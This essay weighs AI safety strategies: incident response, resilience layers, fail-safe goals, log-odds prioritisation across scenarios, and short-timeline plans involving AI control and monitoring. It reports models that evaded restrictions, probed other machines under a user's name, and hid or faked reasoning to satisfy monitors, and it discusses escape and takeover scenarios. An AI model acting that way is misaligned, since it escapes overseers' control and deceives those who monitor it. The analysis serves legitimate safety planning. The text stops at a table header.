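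*Managing frontier AI risk*, from OpenAI, reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, and stopped running them with tools, from 20 September to 1 October. The company abandoned the training run involved and planned a new one with better alignment.

OpenAI's *Control Room* later described a new halt system. The system connects all the jobs in which models produce output on the company's research infrastructure and stops that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It also stops the models if the system itself goes down. In September, by contrast, a broken shutdown mechanism left the model running.

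If someone had decided to stop the September run as soon as they acknowledged the alert, a 35-second halt would have ended it after about 19 minutes. But the 35 seconds start only when someone decides to act, so the system doesn't shorten the time it takes to notice a problem or agree that it is serious. It also covers only OpenAI's own research infrastructure. If a model copied itself to computers elsewhere, the company would need help from whoever controlled them.

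OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face attack that isolated computing environments alone could not contain highly capable models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). The company now monitors most uses of its models, including all internal uses that involve tools. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run (training by trial and error, with rewards for success). It treats full safety cases as a goal to work towards, and admits that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

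Response also includes deciding when to bring a system back. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI gave staff limited access to a model built for long tasks, and it kept looking for ways around restrictions where older models tended to give up. IT Brief reported that the company halted access, studied the failures and used them to build new evaluations. It then improved the model's alignment over long tasks, rebuilt parts of the monitoring and redeployed the model on a restricted basis.

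To check the repairs, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and the company judged all the missed ones to be low-severity. In one missed case, the model had started to explore other running machines under its user's name. The test is better evidence about known failures than about new ones, because it reused situations that had already gone wrong.

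A company can follow this cycle without government help, and even the small, poorly supported safety team in Greenblatt's Plan D could do some of it. But once a system affects people outside the company, governments have to respond too, and they can respond only to incidents they know about. Australian authorities learned in September about an incident from June. The mandatory reports RAND had proposed a year before could have shortened that delay if the law had set a deadline for them.

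Some governments have begun to prepare. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) finds a broad consensus emerging in China that the country should be ready for emergencies caused by AI. Chinese authorities classify AI security incidents alongside natural disasters, and a national standards committee issued an emergency guide for generative AI services in September 2025. In the United States, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) lists incident response among three capacities the federal government needs to build. It calls the government's AI Action Plan a high-level blueprint that leaves open questions about who has the authority to act.

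Those questions are hard to settle during an emergency, which is one reason to rehearse. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise in which participants played the most senior members of the US National Security Council and had to recommend a response to an AI crisis.

### Absorbing harm and recovering from it

Even a good emergency team will miss some incidents, and the harm from those depends on how well the rest of society copes. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) divides protection against extinction into three layers, all of which must fail for humanity to go extinct. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from reaching a global scale, and resilience keeps a global catastrophe from killing everyone.

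Let *p* be the chance that prevention fails, *r* the chance that response then fails, and *s* the chance that resilience fails after that. The probability of extinction is therefore *p* × *r* × *s*. With invented values of 20%, 50% and 10%, it is 1%. Halving any one of the three numbers halves the total to 0.5%, whether that layer was strong or weak to begin with (see *Defense in depth*).

This is an argument for spreading effort across all the layers, but it depends on what the effort achieves. Suppose a year's work reduces a layer's failure rate by five percentage points rather than by half. That work lowers the total risk from 1% to 0.75% if spent on prevention, to 0.9% if spent on response, and to 0.5% if spent on resilience. Resilience benefits most here because it has the lowest failure rate, which a five-point reduction cuts in half. The formula doesn't show which of these improvements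 is achievable or what resources it would take.

A misaligned advanced AI that outwits the emergency services may also be able to defeat society's other defences, in which case *r* and *s* in the formula would both be close to 100%. Halving *s* would still halve the total risk, but society would have to survive half of its encounters with a much smarter opponent, and nobody knows how to achieve that. Resilience helps much more when the AI is destructive but limited, or when people have disabled it after it did great damage.

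The three layers also protect against extinction, which is a different outcome from AI takeover. If an AI took over but let people live, resilience as Cotton-Barratt and colleagues define it would have succeeded. Food stores and shelters might save lives without giving people any way to regain control.

The case is stronger for smaller incidents. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, also from RAND, Jackson (2026) warns that disruptive and damaging AI incidents may become a persistent feature of economies that rely on autonomous agents. He argues that resilience and risk management should be central to a competitive national AI strategy. This gives governments a reason to pay for resilience even if they care little about AI takeover.

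Gruetzemacher also counts preparing infrastructure and institutions as resilience. A water company that keeps staff who can run its pumps by hand can disconnect a compromised AI system without cutting off a city's water. Without those staff, its managers may hesitate to disconnect the AI. Resilience therefore supports response by making it less disruptive to switch systems off, which will matter more as companies hand over more work to AI.

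### If control is lost for good

Some people plan for the case in which neither response nor recovery is possible. Lukas Gloor, of the Center on Long-Term Risk, set out the argument in *Suffering-focused AI safety* (2016), which starts from how much has to go right for an excellent outcome. The right group must build the first superintelligence, have a satisfactory description of good values, know how to give the AI those values, and protect it against many failure modes that are hard to foresee. If each step had an independent 50% chance, all four would succeed about 6% of the time. The figures are only an illustration, and the steps are surely not independent, but failure in at least one is plausible.

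But failures can differ enormously. Gloor's main concern is suffering on a vast scale. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) later discussed risks of such suffering alongside extinction, calling them suffering risks, or s-risks. Gloor argues that avoiding the worst outcomes may be much easier than reaching one very specific good one. He calls a measure fail-safe if it reduces the suffering an AI would cause if people lost control of it.

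One danger is a near miss, in which careful developers almost succeed. They might give an AI the goal of creating happy, human-like beings but misdescribe the conditions that are good for them. The AI could then fill much of the universe with miserable creatures. An AI whose goals had nothing to do with sentient beings might cause less suffering. Gloor therefore wants safety researchers to solve the problems behind the worst near misses first, so that further progress in alignment doesn't make one more likely.

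An AI that is indifferent to people could still cause suffering as a by-product, for example by running detailed simulations of minds to learn about the world. How much suffering it causes may depend on its goal. If its goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, any computer it uses for simulations takes resources away from making paperclips. If its goal is only to protect a single paperclip, it has vast resources left over for precautions, including simulations of possible threats. The modest goal could therefore lead to more suffering, although Gloor notes that an AI with that goal might also be easier to bargain with.

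Gloor applied this reasoning to reinforcement learning. An AI that seizes control of its own reward signal is easy to satisfy, so it might resemble the paperclip protector, and he thought safety work on such systems was particularly promising. Ten years later, reinforcement learning is one of the techniques behind the rapid improvement that worries Mills's sources. But Gloor had pure reinforcement learners in mind, and today's leading models also learn from enormous amounts of human writing. They may acquire goals that concern people, which would make near misses more relevant than his 2016 examples suggest.

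Gloor proposes two measures for what he calls graceful failure. A backup goal is a simpler, less ambitious goal that takes over if the main goal fails certain safety criteria. A dummy goal is for early experiments. It is easy to program and interesting enough to measure progress, but fairly harmless if the AI unexpectedly becomes superintelligent.

He recognises several obstacles. People with different values would have to agree on the safety criteria, and the backup would have to take over in the right circumstances. Teams that ignore safety have little reason to adopt either measure. Research on a particular type of AI might also speed up its development. A follow-up essay, *Focus areas of worst-case AI safety*, concedes that the whole approach is so far mostly theoretical.

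Backup goals are also weak because the same developers, using the same understanding of the AI, would write both the main goal and the test for abandoning it. If they misjudge how the system represents its goals, both could fail together, and a scheming system would have a reason to pass the test. Dummy goals are less practical now that companies train their most capable models on commercially useful work, because developers would have to give up valuable training to use a harmless substitute.

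Gloor says that fail-safe measures should be acceptable, or at worst unobjectionable, to people with almost any values. That is plausible for a backup goal that takes no time away from other work, but researchers' time is scarce. People who think human extinction is nearly as bad as any possible future will prefer to spend that time on preventing takeover, while people who give suffering much greater weight could reasonably spend it on fail-safe measures even if those measures rarely work. Both groups have a strong reason to support a small initial research effort, because so few people have tested whether the measures can work.

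### When response is worthless and when it is decisive

Emergency response works only if people notice the problem, decide to act and stop the system before it is out of reach. On 20 September, this took OpenAI nearly three hours. That is fast enough if an escaping AI needs a week to secure computers elsewhere, but too slow if it needs an hour. Halting the system within 35 seconds would help against the faster AI, if somebody noticed the escape in time.

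Concealment may matter more than speed, because monitors may not detect a scheming AI until it is too late. Mills's sources say that the most advanced internal models have sometimes hidden their reasoning or written misleading reasoning to satisfy human monitors. OpenAI's chief scientist told Fortune that the company had designed its training to reduce the chance that models would learn to do this. If that effort fails and takeover is quick and final, better emergency plans will not help. People who expect such a takeover should work on prevention, or possibly on fail-safe measures, which developers would have to install beforehand.

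How people respond can decide the outcome if the first dangerous systems are too weak to escape for good. These systems may make mistakes, need more computing power than they can steal, or depend on people to keep their machines running. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail once an AI has gained significant control over resources. Detecting the AI a day earlier could therefore mean shutting down one data centre rather than searching for copies across many countries.

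Still, stopping weak systems helps only for a limited time. If the emergency services had a 95% chance of stopping each serious escape, independently of the others, they would have a 36% chance of stopping twenty in a row. At 99%, the chance would be 82%. Real incidents wouldn't be independent, and stronger models would make later ones harder to stop. If companies keep building more capable systems without solving alignment, the emergency services will probably fail to stop one of them.

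What people do between incidents therefore matters a great deal. After the September incident, OpenAI paused for eleven days, repaired its defences and built a better way to halt its models. A longer pause could give researchers time to work on the cause of the misbehaviour. In the AI Futures Project's tabletop exercises, leaders often turned against the race after an incident, but usually too late to stop it. Early incidents that do limited damage could change leaders' minds while a halt would still work, as long as companies report them and don't treat each successful shutdown as proof that their models are safe.

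## Which worlds deserve weight: probability and leverage

Most safety work is worth far more in some worlds than in others. Nobody knows in advance which world will occur, so planners have to weigh each one by both how likely it is and how much they could achieve in it.

### The rule and its two terms

We can divide the future into worlds that don't overlap, as Greenblatt's Plans A to E do. Let *p* be the probability of a world and *s* the chance of a good outcome in it. The total chance of a good outcome, *V*, is the sum of *p* × *s* over all the worlds.

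Suppose there are only two possible worlds. A treaty has a probability of 20% and leads to a good outcome 85% of the time. A race has a probability of 80% and leads to a good outcome 40% of the time. The overall probability of a good outcome, *V*, is then 0.2 × 0.85 + 0.8 × 0.40, or 49%.

People can raise this total by improving the odds within a world. A safety method that raises the race's success rate from 40% to 45% adds 4 percentage points to *V*. They can also make a better world more likely. Diplomacy that raises the treaty's probability from 20% to 25% adds 2.25 points, because it moves 5% of the probability to a world that is 45 points better. For small changes, the general formula is

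Δ*V* = Σ *p* Δ*s* + Σ *s* Δ*p*

The first term is leverage, meaning how much effort changes the outcome in a given world, weighted by that world's probability. In the second term, the probabilities must add up to 100%, so making one world more likely makes others less likely. Shifting probability between two equally dangerous worlds doesn't reduce the overall danger, even if one seems preferable.

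Greenblatt estimates the risk of takeover at 75% under Plan E and 7% under Plan A, so moving one percentage point of probability from E to A cuts the total risk by 0.68 points. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 essay by the head of the think tank CeSIA, gives Greenblatt's estimate for Plan D as about 45% and describes that plan as roughly today's world, with perhaps ten people in each company trying to put safety measures in place. Moving a point from E to D cuts the risk by 0.30 points, and moving that point from D to A cuts the risk by another 0.38. Almost half of the benefit comes from getting companies to support a handful of safety staff, which is much easier than getting a treaty.

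Greenblatt has since concluded that Plan A would reduce the risk by less than he first thought. If the risk under Plan A were 20%, for instance, shifting one percentage point of probability from Plan E to Plan A would reduce overall risk by 0.55 percentage points.

On these figures, if Plan D has a probability of 40%, technical researchers would have to reduce the risk in that world from 45% to 43.3% to achieve as much as an advocate who shifts one percentage point of probability from Plan E to Plan A. People in the field disagree about which is easier.

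### The case for changing political will

The CeSIA essay argues that an additional unit of effort does more good through advocacy than through research. One of its main criticisms of Greenblatt's framework is that it treats political will as fixed, which amounts to dropping the second term of the formula. (Greenblatt's Plan E, which is to raise political will, is an exception.)

The argument begins with known measures that companies don't apply. SaferAI, which rates how AI companies manage risk, gives its highest score, 35%, to Anthropic. A company that copied every best practice already in use somewhere in the industry would score 59%. The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, whom the essay quotes, thinks that about 40 measures, none of which seems very hard, would remove much of the problem. But he has become far more pessimistic about how many of them companies have the time or appetite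 to adopt. The essay accepts that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence reliably, but argues that more research won't help much while companies leave existing results unused.

The essay then attributes this neglect to a lack of awareness. Its author estimates that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk from AI. The essay sorts policymakers into four levels: those who know that serious people see a big problem, those who are convinced of the problem themselves, those who push for safety, and those who push for it even at some personal sacrifice. Forty members of the US Congress have publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control, but the author counts only about three at the highest level.

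The essay adds that the number of such members has grown from a handful in early 2023 and doubles every five and a half months. That rate can't describe the whole period, because an increase from five members to 40 is three doublings in about three and a half years, or one every 14 months. If the faster rate is accurate, it describes a recent surge, and more talk may not lead to votes.

The essay has better evidence that advocacy is neglected. The United States has about 3.6 AI governance researchers for every advocate. Worldwide, the field has around 45 non-technical organisations and 500 people, while the United Nations climate body has admitted 3,907 non-governmental organisations as observers. Of 97 meetings that senior European Commission officials held on AI in 2023, 84 were with industry and 12 with civil society. The essay also reports that only one of 1,534 submissions to a United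 Nations consultation on AI contained the word "takeover", though a keyword search misses submissions that describe the same danger in other words.

Neglect shows that there is room for more advocates, but not how much each could achieve. In the best evidence the essay cites on persuasion, ten-minute doorstep conversations, the most effective method researchers have tested, shifted attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. The essay infers that policymakers need to hear the same message many times from independent people, and asks funders to stop treating repetition as waste. The inference is reasonable, but it implies that convincing each policymaker is expensive. Ministers may respond differently from voters on a doorstep, since they can ask their staff to look into a problem.

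Transformer's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* says that advocates can raise political interest only so far. They can also accept the current level of interest and design policies that reduce AI risk while serving other political goals. For example, a government that cares mostly about competition with China might pay for better security at AI companies. This approach works through the first term of the formula because it improves the odds in a world where political will stays low.

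At the other extreme, *The spectre haunting the AI safety community* promotes a plan by the advocacy group ControlAI to inform lawmakers directly about the risk of extinction. It dismisses work on technical problems such as testing models, which it says are not the bottleneck while companies race to build superintelligence. In the formula, this means *s* hardly responds to technical work in a race. Greenblatt's estimates suggest otherwise, since his Plans D and E both have very little political will but their risk differs by 30 points. But no one has measured the effect of advocacy or of technical work, and people on each side tend to favour the work they already do. The CeSIA essay tells readers to discount its claims for this reason, because its author runs an organisation that does such advocacy.

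### Why middling worlds can come first

Someone working to raise *s* must choose which world to prepare for. The most likely world may not be the best choice, because people may be able to achieve very little there.

Progress can usefully be measured in odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A 40% chance of success means odds of 2 to 3. Suppose a programme of safety work would multiply the odds by 1.5 in any world. In a world with a 40% chance of success, the odds would rise to 1 to 1, raising the chance by 10 points to 50%. In a world with a 2% chance, the same programme would raise it only to about 3%, because so many other things would still have to go right. A world with a 93% chance would gain about two points, since it would probably have succeeded anyway.

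Mathematicians usually work with the logarithm of the odds, or log-odds, because multiplying the odds by a fixed factor always adds the same amount to the log-odds. If *L* is the log-odds of success, the probability of success is *s* = 1/(1 + e^−*L*), and the slope of this curve is *s*(1 − *s*). The slope is greatest, at 0.25, when *s* is 50%, and it approaches zero as *s* nears 0 or 1. If effort adds equally to the log-odds in every world, the value of preparing for a world with probability *p* is proportional to *p* × *s* × (1 − *s*).

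| World | Probability *p* | Chance of success *s* | *p* × *s* × (1 − *s*) | Gain in *V* if the odds rise by half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly hopeless | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.014 | 0.7 points |
| Middling | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.060 | 2.5 points |
| Nearly safe | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.003 | 0.1 points |

The middling world is only about a third as likely as the nearly hopeless one, but effort aimed at it is worth about four times as much.

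This result is sensitive to the first world's chance of success. If that chance were 10% rather than 2%, the world's value would rise from 0.014 to 0.063 and overtake that of the middling world. The two values are equal at about 9.5%. Few people could confidently tell a 2% chance from a 10% chance, so planners shouldn't abandon a likely world merely because it looks bleak.

The assumption that effort adds equally to the log-odds of success in every world may also be wrong. If work instead added the same number of percentage points in every world, the most likely world would deserve priority. Some work also suits only one kind of world. For example, a method that takes two years to apply is useless to a company with a three-month lead.

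Greenblatt's plans are a useful test of the formula. The risks used here for Plans B and C, 15% and 25%, are invented to fit between his figures for A and D. The probabilities in the table below are also invented. One column gives every plan a probability of 20%. The last column gives Plans A to E probabilities of 5%, 10%, 25%, 40% and 20%, on the assumption that low political will is more likely.

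| Plan | Risk of takeover | *s* × (1 − *s*) | Share of total value, equal probabilities | Share of total value, low political will more likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7% | 0.065 | 8% | 2% |
| B | 15% (assumed) | 0.128 | 16% | 6% |
| C | 25% (assumed) | 0.188 | 23% | 24% |
| D | 45% | 0.248 | 30% | 50% |
| E | 75% | 0.188 | 23% | 19% |

Plans C and D together account for 53% of the value in one case and 73% in the other, which fits Greenblatt's advice to concentrate on them. Plan A would have to be almost four times as likely as Plan D for preparing for it to be worth as much as preparing for Plan D.

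The formula gives Plan E more weight than he does. On these figures, a 75% risk leaves as much room for improvement as a 25% risk, so E gets the same weight as C when they are equally likely. But a company that cares nothing about safety probably won't use the methods researchers develop for it, so the same effort would move the log-odds much less. Work in a Plan E world should therefore go mostly into getting out of it.

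### Worlds where trial and error fails

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), John Wentworth argues that people who want to reduce the risk of AI killing everyone should instead concentrate on worlds where trial and error fails. Engineers usually try a design, see what goes wrong and fix it. He reasons that if this works for alignment, humanity will probably survive, so the worlds in which AI kills everyone are mostly ones where it doesn't work.

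Trial and error could fail because AI suddenly becomes far more capable, so that the first dangerous design has to be right, or because a scheming system passes its tests. Wentworth adds less dramatic reasons. A software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages will get programs that fail silently. He thinks training an AI on people's ratings of its behaviour has the same effect, because it rewards the AI for mistakes people overlook. Other problems take too long to appear. No laboratory test of leaded petrol could have revealed harm that emerged only after decades of widespread use.

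The log-odds formula supports half of this argument. Worlds that are almost certain to go well deserve little effort, but so do worlds where success is almost impossible. Suppose that trial and error is equally likely to work or fail. If the chance of success is 90% where it works and 5% where it fails, the formula gives values of 0.045 and 0.024, so the worlds where it works deserve more effort. Wentworth's advice would follow if the chance of success where trial and error works were above 95%, or if researchers had a promising way to get alignment right without testing.

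*Creating worlds where iterative alignment succeeds* (2022) doubts that researchers can solve alignment without iteration, because scientists have hardly ever solved a major problem without experimenting on the thing they were studying. Its main objection is that Wentworth's argument ignores how effort can change which world people end up in. Researchers could build safer environments for testing AI, or keep a set of tests that they never use in training and abandon any model that fails one. They could also test a model more strictly after each round of correction, much as statisticians require stronger evidence when they run many tests on the same data.

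That objection holds only for the parts of a world that people control. They can decide how carefully to contain and test a system, but not whether capabilities will jump suddenly at some level of intelligence, if that depends on how minds work. Research on that question can tell people which world they are in and so help them redirect their work, but it doesn't change any probability in the formula's sense. The post concedes this, but replies that nobody knows whether the world is so unfavourable. For nothing to help, all of the many proposals for safer testing would have to fail.

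OpenAI's repair of its long-task model in 2026 gives some support to both sides. The company used trial and error, but it checked the repairs only against known failures, which is weak protection against the hidden problems that worry Wentworth. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* asks whether developers could start with a fairly powerful AI that is more or less under control and carefully improve it until it reliably accepts correction. Its author takes the possibility seriously but still thinks that trying to build a superintelligence this way would be reckless and would probably fail.

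### Which worlds a success would save

So far *s* has stood for the chance of a good outcome, as if all good outcomes were equally good. Trammell (2018), in *Which World Gets Saved*, shows that this can mislead, because the average value of the future may differ from its value in the cases where it would have been lost without a particular effort.

In Trammell's example, people may become steadily more peaceful, or they may always remain prone to wars and mass torture. An asteroid is as likely to strike one kind of world as the other, so deflecting it saves an average future. Nuclear war is more likely in the violent world, so preventing it disproportionately saves violent futures. If the peaceful future has a 70% probability and a value of 100, and the violent one has a 30% probability and a value of −50, an average future is worth 55. But if nine in ten of the worlds saved from nuclear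 war were violent, those worlds would be worth −35 on average.

Such invented numbers would lead few people to oppose preventing nuclear war, and Trammell meant only to raise the consideration. One commenter replied that broad arguments about what people tend to seek are enough to judge the value of the long-term future, so planners needn't ask which world they are saving. Others pointed out that many nuclear risks come from accidents, which reveal little about how violent people are.

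The idea is more useful for working out what else a plan will need. Another commenter gave the example of defences against biological terrorism. These defences can prevent extinction only if somebody is willing and able to cause it. In that world, broader protection against such people might be better than a defence against one technique. Likewise, an emergency shutdown can save humanity from an AI only if companies have built something that dangerous and failed to control it. Those companies will probably still exist after the shutdown, so the people who plan it should also plan how to keep AI development halted.

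Gloor, who proposed the fail-safe measures for AI, applied Trammell's reasoning to alignment research in a 2022 comment. He suggested that the research matters most if alignment is neither too hard nor too easy, which agrees with the log-odds calculation. Then some people would build misaligned AI unless researchers gave them something better. Alignment research therefore becomes more valuable if others persuade developers to take safety seriously and bring careful teams together so that they lead. Gloor said he wasn't sure the reasoning had ever led him to a useful conclusion, and he found it a little suspicious to imagine only worlds where one's own contribution was pivotal.

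### Playing to your outs

This problem is most extreme for people who are very pessimistic about AI. On 1 April 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a post about what he called dying with dignity. *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply from the same month, summarises him as arguing that humanity is very likely doomed because alignment is extremely hard and nobody has a strategy that could plausibly work. On this summary, he thinks people should maximise the log-odds of survival, and can stay motivated by thinking of each small improvement as dignity. Although the post appeared on April Fools' Day, the reply treats it as mostly serious.

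The reply accepts the aim for the sake of argument and proposes a different attitude, which it takes from the card game *Magic: The Gathering*. A player who is far behind will almost always lose by trying to limit the damage. A good player asks which cards could still win the game and plans for drawing one of them, even if that is unlikely. Such a card is an out. Applied to AI, the argument needs four premises:

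1. On the most likely course of events, humanity loses, and further effort barely changes that.
2. Some less likely developments would give people a real chance.
3. People can identify these developments, or at least some of what they would require.
4. Preparing for them does little harm if they never happen.

If all four are true, people should prepare for the less likely developments. The log-odds formula gives the same answer, since a given gain in log-odds raises the probability of success more in a world with middling odds than in a nearly hopeless one.

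Log-odds can be used to measure progress, but maximising their average when the result is uncertain can lower the overall chance of survival. Suppose the choice is between a certain 6% chance of survival and a coin toss between a 1% chance and a 20% chance. The coin toss gives a 10.5% chance overall, but its average log-odds correspond to a chance of only 4.8%. Anyone who maximised average log-odds would therefore choose the certain 6% and be more likely to die.

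The pessimistic premise is open to dispute. AI of roughly human level may turn out to be easy to align, because models trained on vast amounts of human writing may interpret instructions as people mean them. Fairly simple checks, such as using AI systems to find faults in other AI systems, might catch enough of the remaining problems. Companies could then use large numbers of trustworthy systems for alignment research. This would take luck and a lot of ordinary work, but not brilliant insight or an exceptionally wise government. The hope was more plausible in early 2023, when leading models learned mostly from human writing. Developers have since added far more reinforcement learning, which can train a model to get results by means that nobody intended.

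*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* compares the effort alignment would take with that of earlier engineering projects. Its author thinks making AI safe is harder than making steam engines safe but probably easier than the Apollo programme, and has become less pessimistic over the past five years because of how language models turned out. The author guesses that researchers are perhaps 10–20% of the way there and thinks they are not on track to finish in time. If this is roughly right, the situation is bad because time is short, and ordinary measures that gain time or speed up research are more useful than searching for an unlikely rescue.

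Critics in the discussion under the reply mostly questioned whether people can identify their outs. A card player knows what is in the deck, but nobody has a list of the ways humanity could survive advanced AI. People may prepare for an out that doesn't exist, or ruin several they never noticed. One critic added that a player's out may be "the next few turns will go better than I fear", in which case ordinary sensible play beats any special plan. For AI, this would mean supporting work useful in many worlds, including those where the pessimists have overestimated the difficulty.

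The reply's author admitted to not knowing of any outs, and advised people in that position to look for some while working on things they would probably require. The author expects that in most worlds where humanity wins, somebody found an out and played to it. Having to search for outs weakens the comparison with cards, but it makes the advice safer because much of it becomes advice to do research.

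Other critics worried that a few reckless people could do more harm with the idea than many others did good, because it is much easier to invent a plan that does enormous damage than one that solves the problem. One critic expected that 100 people playing to their outs without shared leadership would often work at cross-purposes. If one group tried to extend the American lead over China while another tried to slow American companies to win China's trust, each would undermine the other's out.

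### Conditioning without self-deception

Planning for an unlikely world means assuming it is the actual one and working out what to do. Yudkowsky warned that people who do this tend to keep adding convenient assumptions. A commenter recalled his view that it can be reasonable to make such an assumption about once, but that after several, people are planning for a fantasy.

The arithmetic supports the warning. Suppose a researcher assumes that AI progress will slow, that the leading company will be careful, that its rivals will copy its methods, that models will not hide their goals, and that a new alignment technique will work. If each assumption has a 50% chance, given the ones before it, all five hold only about 3% of the time. Even if the resulting world has a 50% chance of success, the level at which effort achieves most, its value in the log-odds formula is only 0.008, less than the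 0.014 of the nearly hopeless world in the earlier example. The researcher would have done better to keep planning for the world that looked hopeless. With a single 50% assumption, the value would have been 0.125.

The situation is different if every route to survival requires the same five things. The reply distinguishes comfortable improbabilities from "things that have to work in order to avoid extinction". If five independent steps are all necessary and each has a 50% chance, raising one of them to 60% raises the chance that all five succeed from 3.1% to 3.75%. The gain is small, but the researcher hasn't pretended that the other four steps are more likely than they are. It would be a mistake to treat a step as necessary because one's own plan needs it, when other plans could succeed without it.

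Plans that need fewer things to go right suffer less from this problem. *We need breadth first AI safety plans* recommends preparing first for the broadest branches of the future, because they are the most likely. It praises the report by Barnett and Scher for covering four scenarios, and notes that the halt they favour depends on fewer conditions than the alternatives and could succeed in several ways. Starting with the most likely branches makes sense for a first survey, when nobody yet knows where effort would help. After that, planners should divide further work according to leverage, and a likely branch where people can achieve nothing should get very little.

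The calculation also has to include a plan's effects in worlds it was not designed for. Suppose a plan would raise the chance of success by 10 percentage points in a world with a 5% probability and lower it by one point everywhere else. The expected gain is 0.5 points and the expected loss is 0.95, so the plan lowers the overall chance of success. Exaggerating the evidence to win one decisive vote may have this effect. It could help if lawmakers were about to act, but in every other world it would give them less reason to believe the next warning.

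## Short and long timelines: where effort counts most

The value of safety work also depends on when powerful AI arrives. If AI systems can do all of a company's AI research by the end of 2027, people have about a year and must rely mostly on methods they already have. If that takes until 2045, they have time to train researchers, found institutions and change their minds about what the main danger is. Few projects suit both dates, so planners have to weigh early and late scenarios as they would any others, by how likely each one is and how much their work could change the outcome.

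### A plan for 2027

In *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn set out what an AI company should do if it has very little time. Hobbhahn works at Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models scheme. He imagined a company that fully expects to build human-level AI by 2027 and promises to follow his plan, but won't accept a delay of more than three months.

In January 2025 his median forecast was that an AI could replace a top researcher at an AI company in 2027, and that companies would have between 10,000 and a million automated researchers in 2028. He argued that people who expect such AI later still need a plan for these dates if they give them more than a 10% chance.

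His other assumptions are deliberately pessimistic. Governments sign no major treaty and pass no major law, and nobody is willing to stop racing. Researchers make no breakthrough in alignment, so they have only improved versions of the tools they had in 2025. These assumptions are close to Greenblatt's Plans C and D, with an early date added.

Hobbhahn expects a catastrophe by default unless the company achieves at least two things. It must protect its model weights to level 4 or higher on a five-level security scale by the time its AI can replace a top researcher. Otherwise somebody could steal the model, or the model could copy itself out, and most other safety work would be ineffective. The company must also make sure the first AI to speed up alignment research greatly, perhaps tenfold, isn't scheming successfully. It could then use that AI to do 100 years' worth of human safety research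 in less than a year and apply the results to the next system.

The main defence against scheming depends on whether people can read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. If the chain of thought is readable and accurate, the company should monitor it closely, along with the model's actions. To keep it readable, Hobbhahn thinks developers should accept double the cost in ordinary uses and up to five times the cost in high-stakes ones. If it isn't readable, the company should rely mainly on AI control, an approach from Redwood Research. Control researchers assume the model is scheming and look for ways to get useful work from it without letting it do serious harm. In either case, the company should use the other defence as a backup.

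He also wants researchers to learn far more about how scheming develops, for example by checking 100 million real model responses for signs of it. Company security teams should get each new model about three months before release so they can use it to strengthen their defences. He gives lower priority to research on the fundamentals of alignment because he thinks it is too risky to depend on when time is so short.

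Hobbhahn acknowledges the plan's gaps, comparing it to a car design that adds brakes but doesn't consider seatbelts. The plan doesn't estimate how much risk each measure removes or provide evidence that the measures would fail in different situations. It may also be inconsistent, since a company that refuses to wait more than three months might also refuse to pay double for readable reasoning.

One reader pointed out that the plan leaves out governments almost entirely. A plan centred on them would include demonstrations of dangerous capabilities, briefings for senior officials, emergency preparations, and designs for regulation that are ready if politicians become interested. The reader thought such interest could arise suddenly, because the United States has changed course quickly on security before, such as after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

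By late 2026 the two minimum conditions looked far from assured. In August the AI Futures Project judged that Anthropic and OpenAI had not even reached level 3, because they were not secure against their own AI agents, though it thought they might rate higher on protecting model weights alone. If the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning, as Mills's sources say, Hobbhahn's preferred defence is weaker and control matters more.

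### Why early worlds might count for more

Greenblatt thinks most people in the field should focus on short timelines. In 2026 he put the chance that AI research would be fully automated at about 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five, so the early worlds were not a majority on his own estimate. He wants them to get extra weight for several reasons:

- Fewer people are working on the problem now than will be later.
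- Less will have changed by the time AI arrives, so people can aim their work at the right companies, techniques and politicians.
- Early worlds are riskier, and he thinks most kinds of work achieve more in risky worlds.
- People reason better about concrete, nearby events.
- Work aimed at early arrival usually remains useful if AI comes late, while work aimed at late arrival is less useful if AI comes early.

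The argument from risk is probably weaker than it seems, because under the log-odds formula the same work reduces risk most where the risk is near 50%, not where it is highest. If the risk of takeover is 50% in early worlds and 20% in late ones, the work would reduce the risk about 1.6 times as much in the early worlds (0.25 against 0.16). If the early risk were 90%, the work would reduce it less than in the late worlds.

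Neglect could matter more. If each doubling of the field adds the same amount of safety, one more person achieves a third as much in a field three times as large. The research group Forethought estimates that the effective altruism community, which many people in AI safety belong to, has grown by 10–25% a year. A field growing at 25% a year would triple in five years, while one growing at 10% would take more than eleven.

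*Timelines to what?* (Levin, 2026) turns these arguments into a calculation. Levin objects to treating the arrival of transformative AI as a deadline, because people will make many important decisions in the years before and after it. He therefore starts from how important each period's decisions will be. Greenblatt suggested to him that about 15% of this importance falls before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. These dates are noticeably later than Greenblatt's dates for the automation of AI research.

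Levin then multiplies each share by the leverage people have in that kind of world. He counts work for worlds before 2029 three times as heavily as work for 2029–2036, and work for later worlds a third as heavily. The results are 45, 25, 20 and 13.3. Dividing each by their total, 103.3, gives 44%, 24%, 19% and 13%.

The multipliers come from a 2024 internal survey at Coefficient Giving, a funder of AI safety work. Levin used the median answers to a slightly different question, and says they are quite possibly "totally wrong". The last two columns of the table show the results with weaker multipliers.

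| Period | Importance of decisions | Levin's multipliers (3, 1, 1, ⅓) | Weaker (2, 1, 1, ½) | Weakest (1.5, 1, 1, ⅔) |
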